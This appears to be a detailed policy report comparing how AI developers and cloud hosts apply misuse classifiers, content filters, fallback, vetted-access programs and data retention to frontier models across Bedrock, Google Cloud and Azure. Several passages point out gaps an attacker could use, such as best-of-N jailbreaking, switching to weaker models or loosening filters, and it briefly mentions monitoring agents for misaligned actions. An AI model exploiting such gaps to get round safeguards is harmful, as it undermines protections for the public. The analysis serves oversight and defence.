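Indirect evidence suggests that Bedrock also has those two classifiers. Anthropic says that its billing rules for refusals "apply on every platform", and those rules include charges for `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`. AWS tells Fable 5.1 customers that the charge for a refused request depends on its category. The simplest explanation is that Bedrock uses the full set of categories, though a shared billing rule could include categories that a particular service never uses.

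Google gives less detail. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes Google's own image classifier from the trust and safety filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". This confirms that Google receives filters from Anthropic along with the models. Google does not list the subjects these filters cover, and the word "shipped" does not specify how quickly Google installs updates.

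As of June 2026, Microsoft said on its page about Claude in Foundry that Fable 5 "applies additional input/output classifiers" that may refuse requests under "dual-use safeguard policies". So the classifiers check both the request and the answer, a detail that neither AWS nor Google specifies. Microsoft does not name cybersecurity or biology as the areas covered, though AWS uses "dual-use" for both.

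Anthropic provides better evidence about Foundry, where it operates Claude. When a deployment runs on Azure's infrastructure, the prompts and answers that Anthropic retains stay on Azure, but "safety classifier scores" go to Anthropic's own systems. Classifiers must therefore be scoring traffic on these deployments. This applies to Opus 5.5, which customers can run on either Azure's or Anthropic's infrastructure. Fable 5.2 is available on Foundry only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic can update its classifiers there without Microsoft's help.

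The launch posts from Microsoft and Google Cloud add almost no information. Both companies described Fable 5 as having "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for general use". The identical wording suggests that Anthropic supplied it, so the posts are better treated as one statement from Anthropic than as confirmation by two cloud companies.

### Why a missing line in the documentation proves little

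AWS's shorter list does not show that Bedrock lacks the two classifiers it leaves out. AWS writes its model cards to help developers build software, and it may have named only the blocks that most customers will encounter. A bank's programmers, for example, need to know that questions about security may be blocked, but few of them would ask about designing AI chips.

Anthropic's own documentation has similar gaps. The opening list in *Refusals and fallback* names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but not Fable 5.2, although the Covered Models page treats it as a model with real-time classifiers. Anthropic's guide to fallback and billing for Fable 5 lists only three categories, omitting `frontier_llm`. The clearest example is the hidden safeguard, a protection that Fable 5 briefly had and that produced no refusal message.

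Documents also go out of date at different speeds. AWS's description of Fable 5 says customers aren't charged for a request blocked before the model starts, and Microsoft said the same in June. This matched Anthropic's rules at the time, but Anthropic now charges for such requests in three categories on every platform. AWS's description of Fable 5.1 reflects the change. Since AWS's pages on the two models give different billing rules, lists of classifiers can also differ from page to page.

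None of this shows that the unmentioned classifiers are present. A customer could easily get some evidence by sending harmless requests about training large AI models to Fable 5.1 on Bedrock and checking the category of any refusal. One refusal marked `frontier_llm` would show that the classifier is there. Normal answers would be weaker evidence that it is absent, because the requests might have been too harmless to trigger it.

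Even where a cloud service is certain to have a classifier, its version may differ from the one on Anthropic's own API. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, it said in its help article that the cloud services would get the update later.

### Filters that the clouds add

Some cloud filters on Claude are separate from Anthropic's classifiers. Google scans for child sexual abuse material in images sent to any Anthropic model it hosts, in every supported region, but does not check the models' outputs. AWS screens both input and output images on Bedrock, according to its abuse detection documentation.

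Bedrock's wider screening has little effect for Claude, because AWS lists Fable 5 as supporting image input but not image output, so there are no generated images to filter. The screening would matter for other companies' models that produce images.

Google's filter also reports blocks differently, returning HTTP 200 with a `blockReason` field whose value means "prohibited content" instead of Anthropic's `stop_reason` and category. Testers would miss these blocks if they searched only for Anthropic's format, and would wrongly attribute them to Anthropic's classifiers if they counted all blocks together.

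It is less clear whether Microsoft's default safety settings cover Claude. Microsoft says in its documentation for the older version of its Foundry portal that it applies these settings to all models except audio models. They target hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). Read literally, "all models" includes Claude, but the rule may not apply because Microsoft classes Claude as a non-Microsoft product and Anthropic operates the service.

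Customers can add further protection. AWS sells configurable filters for Bedrock, and Google Cloud promotes Model Armor as protection against prompt injection and attacks through a model's tools. These products mostly protect the customer's own system. They do little to make up for a weak biology classifier, because a customer seeking help with a weapon would have no reason to turn them on.

### Why missing fallback mainly costs convenience

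After a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, another Claude model can often answer it. Anthropic's own apps automatically send blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered, and can turn the feature off.

API customers have to set up fallback. For server-side fallback, they add a `fallbacks` parameter to their requests. If a classifier declines a request, Anthropic's servers run it on a recommended model, or on up to three models the customer has listed in order, and return one reply that identifies the model that answered. Errors and overloads do not trigger fallback. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation that include the parameter can go straight to the weaker fallback model, which avoids repeating an attempt that would probably be declined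 again.

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed server-side fallback as a beta feature on the Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS, but not on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. It is still unavailable on those three, but Google Cloud customers can now use it through a newer service that Anthropic, rather than Google, manages. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says that this service will get all Claude models and features at launch.

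It is now less clear whether Claude Platform on AWS supports server-side fallback. Anthropic's current fallback instructions list only the Claude API and the Anthropic-managed Google service. However, Anthropic says that Claude Platform on AWS has the same features as the first-party API apart from a list of exceptions, and server-side fallback isn't among them. Anthropic probably still offers fallback there and left the platform out of the instructions.

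On the remaining channels, the customer's software can do the same by checking the reply for "refusal" and resending the request to an Opus model. Anthropic supplies code for this that works on any platform. AWS also has a beta feature on its bedrock-runtime endpoint: when Fable 5.1 refuses a request, the reply can include a credit that makes a retry on Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 cheaper, because AWS bills the earlier conversation as already stored.

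Fallback leaves the original request blocked on Fable 5, and the second model, Opus, has its own safeguards. The server-side version gives someone seeking dangerous help nothing they couldn't get by asking Opus directly, and where it is missing, they can replace it with a few lines of code. Sending later requests straight to Opus doesn't protect Fable 5 from repeated attempts, because an attacker can avoid this by leaving out the fallback parameter.

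Fallback could still affect protection indirectly. Anthropic can justify a wide safety margin partly because most people affected by it still get a useful answer. Customers who get only a refusal have more reason to press for looser classifiers or switch to another company's model.

The table brings the documentation together by channel. "Latest" refers to pages from between September and December 2026.

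| Channel | Documented classifiers | Cloud's own filters on Claude | Server-side fallback, June 2026 | Server-side fallback, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Five refusal categories (Anthropic, latest) | Not applicable | Yes, beta | Yes, beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Refusals for all models, with no separate list of areas (Anthropic, undated) | None documented | Yes, beta | Probably; not among the listed exceptions |
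| Amazon Bedrock | Cybersecurity and biology for Fable 5 (June); cybersecurity and life sciences for Fable 5.1 (September) (AWS) | Image screening; optional configurable filters | No | No; retry credit in beta on bedrock-runtime |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Filters that come with Anthropic's models, areas not named (Google Cloud, undated) | Screening of images in requests; optional Model Armor | No | No |
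| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Refusals for all models, with no separate list of areas (Anthropic, undated) | Unclear whether Google's image screening applies | Not listed | Yes, beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Input and output classifiers for dual-use policies on Fable 5 (Microsoft, June); stored classifier scores for Azure-hosted models (Anthropic, latest) | Default filters, unclear whether they apply to Claude | No | No |

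## What is documented for OpenAI, Google and xAI models

AWS and Microsoft both sell OpenAI's models, but they document different protections for them. AWS says OpenAI's real-time misuse classifiers run on Bedrock. Microsoft describes its own configurable content filter, which covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm but has no category for dangerous biology or cyberattacks. It is unclear from Microsoft's documentation whether OpenAI's classifiers also run on Azure.

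### How Azure's content filter works

Suppose a shop has built a customer service chatbot on Azure OpenAI, and a user types a threat against an employee. According to Microsoft, a group of classifiers rates the message safe, low, medium or high in each of the four harm categories. By default, the filter blocks anything rated medium or high, and the shop's software then receives an HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter`.

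If the message passes, the model writes an answer, which the classifiers also rate. A blocked answer comes back with HTTP 200 and a `finish_reason` of `content_filter`, usually without any text. If the chatbot displays answers as the model writes them, the user may see the beginning before the filter stops the rest.

The ratings depend on context. In the violence category, Microsoft rates a mild fight scene in a novel as low, instructions for hurting a particular person as medium, and terrorist propaganda and recruitment as high. It rates violent words as safe when they appear in a medical, scientific or historical context.

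Other classifiers give a yes-or-no result. One checks for prompt attacks, which are attempts to override the model's rules, for example by telling it to play a character without restrictions. Others check answers for protected material, such as song lyrics or code copied from public repositories. In June 2026, Microsoft also listed checks specific to images, including one for deceptive pictures of political candidates.

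Customers can set a threshold for each harm category, with separate settings for prompts and answers. The shop could tighten the filter to also block content rated low, or loosen it to block only content rated high, without asking Microsoft. An Azure OpenAI customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off or have it label content without blocking it. The checks for prompt attacks and protected material are optional, although a customer may need the code check to qualify for Microsoft's copyright protection.

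The filter also fails open. If it is down or too slow, the model still answers and the response includes a note that the content wasn't filtered, according to Microsoft's documentation from November 2025. That may be sensible for a shop that would rather risk an occasional rude answer than have its chatbot stop working, but it would be a poor choice for a classifier meant to block help with biological weapons.

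Microsoft trained and tested the four main classifiers in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish, and warns that quality may vary in others. The same filter setting may therefore be weaker in Hindi or Polish.

### What OpenAI's own classifiers look for

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system for detecting misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on these subjects. A second model, trained to reason about safety, then classifies the type of threat the answer might involve and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

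For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal calculations as it writes. When they detect a pattern that often precedes harmful content, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ between models.

The two systems differ most clearly on requests with no violent language. For example, OpenAI says its system restricts ordinary users from getting help troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment. Azure's filter would probably rate the same request as safe, because it is a scientific question that contains no threat. A user who stated a plan to kill people with the virus might trigger the filter's violence category, but anyone with such a plan could leave it out of the request.

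Azure's filter has a similar gap in cybersecurity. Its check for prompt attacks detects attempts to manipulate the AI model, so it does not cover a straightforward request for code to break into a hospital's computers.

| | Azure's content filter | OpenAI's misuse classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| Who sets the threshold | The customer, within limits | OpenAI |
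| Can a customer loosen it? | Yes; switching it off needs approval | Only through a program for vetted users, which keeps some blocks |
| Main purpose | Keeping an application's content acceptable | Preventing severe harm to the public |

An Azure customer could therefore set every harm category to its strictest level and still have little protection against the misuse that is the main focus of safety frameworks.

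### Whether OpenAI's classifiers run on Azure

Microsoft operates Azure OpenAI. Its *Transparency Note* describes the service as fully managed, and Microsoft's *gpt-5* page describes the model as "managed by Microsoft" with "no third-party dependencies". The second phrase comes from a passage about buying and managing models, not safety systems, but it is consistent with a service that can answer requests without sending them to OpenAI. If OpenAI's classifiers run on Azure, Microsoft probably runs them.

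Microsoft has the legal right to run OpenAI's models itself. In April 2026, the two companies changed their agreement to let OpenAI sell its products to customers of any cloud. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft* reported that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The licence might cover the classifiers as well as the models, but that would not prove that Microsoft uses the classifiers.

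OpenAI's description of how its real-time safeguards work also leaves the question open. It covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's API, but doesn't mention Azure. OpenAI adds that its rules for acting against suspicious accounts vary by "product surface", but doesn't explain whether a cloud service counts as one.

In a post on GPT-5 for startups, Microsoft reported that its AI Red Team found GPT-5 safer than OpenAI's earlier o3 model. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks and refused to write code that could be used as a weapon. This result concerns refusal training, which would carry over to Azure with the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes the training method, safe completions, which teaches the model to give a useful general answer to a sensitive question while leaving out dangerous detail.

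Three arrangements are plausible on Azure. Microsoft may run OpenAI's classifiers without describing them in its filter documentation. It may look for the same misuse with its own abuse monitoring, which it says detects possible violations of its terms. Or it may rely on refusal training and the general content filter.

The filter documentation is weak evidence against the first arrangement. Microsoft tells developers that a blocked request returns an error naming the category responsible, and neither biology nor cybersecurity is among the categories. If Microsoft were blocking biology questions, it would probably list the category, because developers would want to know why their requests failed. But Microsoft could report such a block in another way or leave it undocumented, as Anthropic did with some of its classifiers in parts of its documentation. Customers' reports of blocked requests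 may be more informative than the official pages.

### How much a missing classifier would matter

The answer depends heavily on which OpenAI model the customer is using. OpenAI tested several models against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts without the classifiers that it uses in production. The results therefore show roughly what protection a customer would meet on a channel that had the weights but no classifiers:

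| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so the test was especially hard on those models. The figures therefore don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol answers 94 percent of dangerous biology questions. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that the newer models had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks.

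Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier stops 95 percent of the attacks that get past the model's own refusals. For high-risk biology prompts, the shares that succeed would be:

GPT-5.6 Sol: 94.2% without the classifier, 94.2% × 0.05 ≈ 4.7% with it

GPT-6 Astra: 2.7% without the classifier, 2.7% × 0.05 ≈ 0.1% with it

Without the classifier, 20 times as many attacks would succeed on each model. Nearly every attack on GPT-5.6 Sol would then succeed, while most attacks on Astra would still fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, depends far more on safeguards outside its weights, so a cloud that keeps selling older models without classifiers would take a much larger risk than one that sells only Astra.

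Even refusals trained into a model can depend on who operates it. OpenAI trained Astra with an additional, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it considers high risk. The model then declines many ambiguous requests that it would normally answer. This ability is in the weights, so it would be present wherever Astra is hosted, but someone has to identify the suspicious accounts and turn it on for them. On a cloud-operated service, that would require either the cloud company's own monitoring or a warning from OpenAI.

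### OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock

OpenAI's commercial models came to Bedrock much later than to Azure. Amazon (2026) dates the limited preview to April 28, 2026, and general availability to July 9 for GPT-5.6 and September 8 for Astra. OpenAI had published Astra's system card five days before that model's release on Bedrock.

AWS was much more explicit than Microsoft about the safeguards. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* lists refusals by the model, "real-time misuse classifiers", continuous monitoring and action against accounts that repeatedly break the rules. It attributes these safeguards to OpenAI and states that on Bedrock "these protections sit on top of hardware-level security". One of the post's three authors works at OpenAI, so the statement is better evidence than a cloud company's description of another company's product.

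AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* says that Astra's automated safeguards monitor for misuse in real time, can pause or stop activity, and "work within the Amazon Bedrock service boundary". So the classifiers that check a Bedrock customer's request apparently run inside AWS's service and don't send the text to OpenAI.

AWS's abuse detection rules support this account. AWS keeps traffic flagged by a classifier for every OpenAI model except gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and the two versions of GPT OSS Safeguard. This rule would have no purpose if no classifier were flagging traffic on the models it covers. The four exceptions are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a classifier, so flagging their traffic on Bedrock would do little to stop a determined attacker.

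AWS does not say what the classifiers cover or who built them. Most likely, OpenAI built them to cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as on its own API. AWS calls the safety system OpenAI's and says OpenAI requires flagged traffic to be retained. AWS also sells vetted customers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work, which implies that the ordinary version has stricter cybersecurity safeguards.

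The activation classifiers read the model's internal calculations during a request, so AWS could not easily build them without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI could not run them from outside Bedrock. If Bedrock has them, the two companies must have installed them together in AWS's system for running the model. AWS does not mention them, though OpenAI used them on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra before it released Astra. Bedrock could have the two-stage system without the activation classifiers, and a customer would struggle to tell.

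### Differences between Bedrock and OpenAI's own API

The documentation shows one difference in human review. On its own services, OpenAI may have a person examine an account that its systems have flagged for biological or cyber risk. AWS (2026) says that on Bedrock, software processes flagged traffic for the specialised cybersecurity models and for Astra. In its data retention documentation, AWS adds that its staff review content only when a model's developer requires it, and it names only Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as models with this requirement.

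A suspicious series of requests to Astra might reach a human investigator at OpenAI but only an automated system at AWS. Human investigators are slower than software and see only a small share of the traffic, but they can recognise new kinds of attack that the software has no category for. OpenAI accepted this difference in monitoring when it agreed to sell through Bedrock, perhaps because many Bedrock customers want a guarantee that nobody will read their data.

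Monitoring after the event also has less data to draw on when OpenAI's models run on Bedrock. OpenAI's own API logs all usage by default, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, while AWS's rule for OpenAI's models covers only what a classifier has already flagged. If the real-time classifier misses an attack on Bedrock, the later search for abuse will probably miss it too.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment, which means doing something the user did not ask for, such as deleting files or copying private data. The monitoring system covers ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface for developers. It does not cover the older Chat Completions API, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Some Responses API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can send an alert but cannot connect the steps of a task or pause the task.

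Protection therefore varies between two interfaces that OpenAI runs, and Bedrock adds another. Classmethod's *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes calling Astra through Converse, AWS's own interface, as well as through interfaces compatible with OpenAI's. AWS has not said whether misalignment monitoring covers Converse. If Converse lets Astra reason and use tools together, OpenAI's reason for excluding Chat Completions from that monitoring would not apply to it. AWS's statement that safeguards can "pause or stop activity" might refer to the monitoring, although AWS describes these safeguards as a protection against misuse.

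OpenAI's published test results don't separate Bedrock from OpenAI's own service. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. Four private companies looked for serious jailbreaks through a special testing API and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. These results would apply to Bedrock only if AWS runs the same classifier versions and thresholds as OpenAI.

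### Gemini on Google's two channels

Google sells Gemini to developers through the Gemini Developer API, aimed at individuals and small teams, and through Vertex AI, aimed at companies that already use Google Cloud.

At the end of 2025, Google's adjustable filters were very similar on the two channels. On both, they covered harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and Google left them off by default for its recent models. Developers could turn them on and choose how strict they were. Customers could not switch off the protection against child sexual abuse material on either channel.

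The Developer API blocked content based only on the probability that it was harmful, while Vertex AI customers could have the filter consider severity too. Two customers could therefore choose the same threshold and get different results. For example, a filter based on probability would be more likely to block a sentence that is almost certainly a minor insult than one that has a small chance of being a serious threat, but a filter that also considers severity might block the threat.

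These settings show little about how Google protects against biological weapons. The filter for dangerous content is off by default, and any customer can leave it off, so it cannot be the main barrier to a catastrophe. Google must rely on refusal training or on other systems outside the adjustable filters. Refusal training would be the same on both channels for the same version of the model, but the filter settings don't show what other systems Google has or where they run.

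Google's safety reporting doesn't separate the channels either. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed the Gemini API and Vertex AI among the places customers could use the model, but gave safety results only for the model as a whole. Google controls both services, so their safeguards are probably the same, but it has not published a comparison.

### Grok on Azure

A cloud service can also be stricter than the developer's own service. When Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on Azure in May 2025, TechCrunch reported that these versions were more restricted than the Grok models on Elon Musk's social network X.

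On X, Grok is a consumer chatbot with its own instructions about tone and personality. Developers who buy Grok through xAI's API do not necessarily get those instructions, so the report does not establish that Azure is stricter than the API. A model can also seem more restrained on Azure just because nobody has told it to be provocative.

The evidence is firmer that Azure adds a content filter to Grok. According to Microsoft's documentation, its default safety settings cover all the text models in Foundry, which would mean that Azure checks Grok's prompts and answers for the same four categories of harm as it does for OpenAI's models. It is less clear than for OpenAI's models that customers would need permission to turn the filter off, because Microsoft's approval rule refers specifically to Azure OpenAI.

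Microsoft's filter should block the kind of output behind Grok's best-known failure, its posts on X praising Hitler in July 2025. Microsoft places the glorification of Nazis at the highest severity level in its hate category, which even the loosest setting available to customers without approval should block. In this case, a host can make up for weak training by the developer, because its filter doesn't depend on what the model has learned to refuse.

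The same filter would do much less to block biological misuse. In its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, xAI described separate filters on its own API and website that rejected requests about biological and chemical weapons. If those filters did not also run on Azure, Grok would have had stronger safeguards against hate speech there than on xAI's own service, but weaker safeguards against requests about these weapons.

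### Two ways to divide the work

These cases include two approaches to protecting a model on another company's cloud. In one, the developer builds the classifiers, supplies them with the model and decides what they block, as OpenAI apparently does on Bedrock and Anthropic does with Claude. In the other, the host puts its own filter in front of many models and lets each customer adjust it, as Microsoft does on Azure.

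They differ mainly in whom the filter is meant to stop. Azure's filter is designed for honest customers whose users, or the model itself, may cause trouble. A shop that runs a chatbot wants to block abuse, so Microsoft can safely let it choose the threshold. A hospital may need a looser self-harm filter than a toy company, and it knows its patients better than Microsoft does.

Classifiers for biology and cybersecurity have to work even if the customer is the attacker. Microsoft's approval requirement would stop an attacker from removing the filter completely, but the attacker could still loosen it considerably without approval. Customers should therefore not control this kind of safeguard unless somebody has checked who they are and why they need that control.

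The developer can also train a classifier on its own model's internal calculations, which would be hard for a host to do for dozens of models from different companies. But a developer's classifiers protect only its own models. If a cloud sells one company's model with strong classifiers alongside a similarly capable model with none, an attacker can switch to the second without opening a new account.

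Host filters have the advantage there, because Microsoft can apply the same minimum filtering to every model it sells. It could add biology and cybersecurity categories that customers cannot adjust. Because these classifiers would have to work for every model, they would probably be less precise than OpenAI's and might block more legitimate research. They would still be useful for models whose developers provide little protection.

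The two kinds of filter can already run together on Bedrock, where AWS customers can add configurable guardrails to OpenAI's models while OpenAI's classifiers work separately. On Azure, Microsoft could clarify with little effort whether OpenAI's classifiers also run there. It already tells developers how to check that the default content filter is active by sending a prompt that should trigger a block. A similar test for the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, using a harmless phrase that they always reject, would let any customer check for them without asking a dangerous question.

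## Who can get filters relaxed, and on which cloud

Some customers have good reasons to ask for what the classifiers block. For example, a penetration tester, hired to break into a company's systems and report the weaknesses, needs working exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run verification programs that relax some safeguards for vetted customers. If only one of two channels offers such a program, the channels differ even when their default filters are identical.

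A test run from an ordinary account would not detect this difference. Suppose two clouds each block 90 percent of exploit requests by default, and vetted security firms send 30 percent of those requests. If only the first cloud exempts the firms, it blocks 0.70 × 90% = 63 percent of all exploit requests, but the test would still measure 90 percent on both clouds.

The lower figure isn't necessarily worse for safety. If the vetting works, the extra answers go to people defending systems, and the second cloud is less useful to them. The exemption becomes dangerous if an attacker can pass the vetting or steal a vetted firm's credentials.

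### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In July 2026, Anthropic offered its Cyber Verification Program on its own services and on Microsoft Foundry, but not on Bedrock or Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approved members could do otherwise blocked work that might help either attackers or defenders, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone.

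The choice of channels matched who operated them, since Anthropic could presumably relax a customer's safeguards on Foundry without another company's help.

In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced its single level of access with three tiers and added Google Cloud. It also added Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, but does not loosen the filters on Fable itself. A vetted customer who wants Fable's full abilities therefore has to use Mythos.

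| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | None for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

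Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access might supply a professional accreditation. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

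By December, Anthropic listed all three tiers on every major cloud, though with different conditions:

| Channel | July 2026 | December 2026 | What the customer must do in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Available | All tiers | Assign access to particular workspaces |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Not listed separately | All tiers | Link an AWS account |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | All tiers, for a limited group | Hold an exemption from data retention or, later, use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
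| Google Cloud, Google managed | Not available | All tiers | Link a project and share data with Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Not listed | All tiers | Link a project |
| Microsoft Foundry | Available | All tiers | Deploy a Claude model and link an Azure subscription |

A security firm's approval doesn't extend to its clients. The firm needs separate approval to offer a service in which its own staff use Claude and clients receive only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let users write their own prompts. Without these limits, one approved firm could give its clients access to Claude with weaker safeguards.

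### Linking a cloud account

A cloud customer first has to show Anthropic that it controls the account it wants to exempt. Suppose a security firm uses Claude on the Google-managed service. An administrator creates a free Anthropic account, signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal, enters the firm's Google Cloud project ID and runs a command the portal supplies. The firm can then apply, and if Anthropic approves, the administrator turns on the tier for that project.

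Only the Google-managed service requires the firm to accept an extra safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. On AWS, an administrator instead enters the 12-digit account number and creates a verification role, a set of permissions that lets the portal confirm that the firm controls the account. On every cloud, access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval.

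Anthropic documents tighter controls for its first-party API than for linked cloud accounts. In the Claude Console, where API customers manage their accounts, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's security rules. If a Red Team customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards. Anthropic describes no equivalent automatic checks for linked accounts, although cloud customers must promise to follow the security rules.

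On a cloud, the exemption can also cover more of a company's traffic. In October, Anthropic said approved access on Claude Platform on AWS, its own Google Cloud service and Foundry applied to every workspace. A company that ran penetration tests and a public chatbot in the same linked account might therefore relax the filters for both, although using the exemption for customers without approval would break the program's terms. Anthropic recommends putting each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, which cloud customers have to arrange themselves.

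### The 30-day rule and Bedrock's retention modes

Anthropic normally requires members of the program to accept data retention, so that there is a record of any misuse. It has a similar rule for all customers of its Covered Models, which include the Fable and Mythos models. Since June 9, 2026, it has required prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026).

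The rule targets attacks that can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. Each version might look like an ordinary failed request, but the whole series is suspicious.

Consumer accounts already had retention, so the rule mainly changed things for organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). The practical steps depend on the channel:

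- On the Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS, the customer turns on retention for the workspaces that need Covered Models, and Anthropic handles the data.
- On Foundry, the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a ZDR customer needs a second subscription.
- On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the customer turns on retention with the cloud provider, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

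Bedrock's version was confusing from the start. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS set up the required data sharing with Anthropic through a mode called `provider_data_share` and warned customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. But Anthropic said in a help article that retained data stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, suggested that both could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

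By the release of Fable 5.1, AWS had replaced this sharing with its own review, under a mode called `aws_review`, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE's repost of AWS's announcement.

AWS's November documentation orders the modes from least to most permissive as `none`, `default`, `aws_review` and the legacy `provider_data_share`. The customer chooses the most permissive mode it will allow, and each model has a minimum. Fable 5 needs at least `aws_review`, so a customer who chooses `none` cannot use it. Even if a customer chooses `aws_review`, AWS keeps no traffic from Claude Opus 4.8, whose minimum is `none`.

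An ordinary customer therefore cannot use Fable on Bedrock without having their traffic stored. AWS keeps all traffic from Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, searches it with software, and may have staff review whatever a classifier flags.

AWS makes an exception for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring system that Anthropic is introducing. They can use these models with zero data retention (ZDR) until December 31, 2026, though AWS's September announcement limited this to internal use. Because ZDR traffic isn't stored, nobody can search it later for patterns that the real-time classifiers missed.

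### The objection to compulsory sharing

Farris objected that the June arrangement destroyed Bedrock's main advantage. Many regulated companies had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data from the model developers. Without that separation, he argued, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

Under the requirement, companies would have to add Anthropic to their lists of data processors and revise contracts. European companies also had to consider whether US authorities could demand the data from Anthropic. InfoQ quoted a German practitioner who called the requirement a "deal breaker", and a user with health data who had the necessary legal agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic.

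Farris also criticised the launch because anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for an entire account with one API call, and because AWS logged such calls separately from ordinary Bedrock activity. A security team monitoring Bedrock could therefore still miss the change.

These objections were strong on privacy and contractual grounds, but under the old arrangement nobody could detect an attack spread over many requests, because the traffic wasn't stored. Anthropic also wanted the data for safety reviews, and it says it has never trained models on enterprise data without explicit permission. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic had acknowledged in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention.

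AWS's switch to its own review resolved the complaint about sharing data with the developer, but it did not help banks or law firms that couldn't let any outsider, including AWS, read their data.

### Two ways to monitor without reading the data

In August, OpenAI was the first to announce an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to begin rolling it out in September. The customer's data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related requests.

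Suppose somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and asks in another which security tools would detect an intruder. If the monitoring software connects the two and raises an alert, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can see the conversations only if the customer shares them, for example to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

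On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). A bank using EFS can store its activity data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a moving window of recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse or stolen credentials, and send alerts to the bank, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says its own employees do not have to review the alerts.

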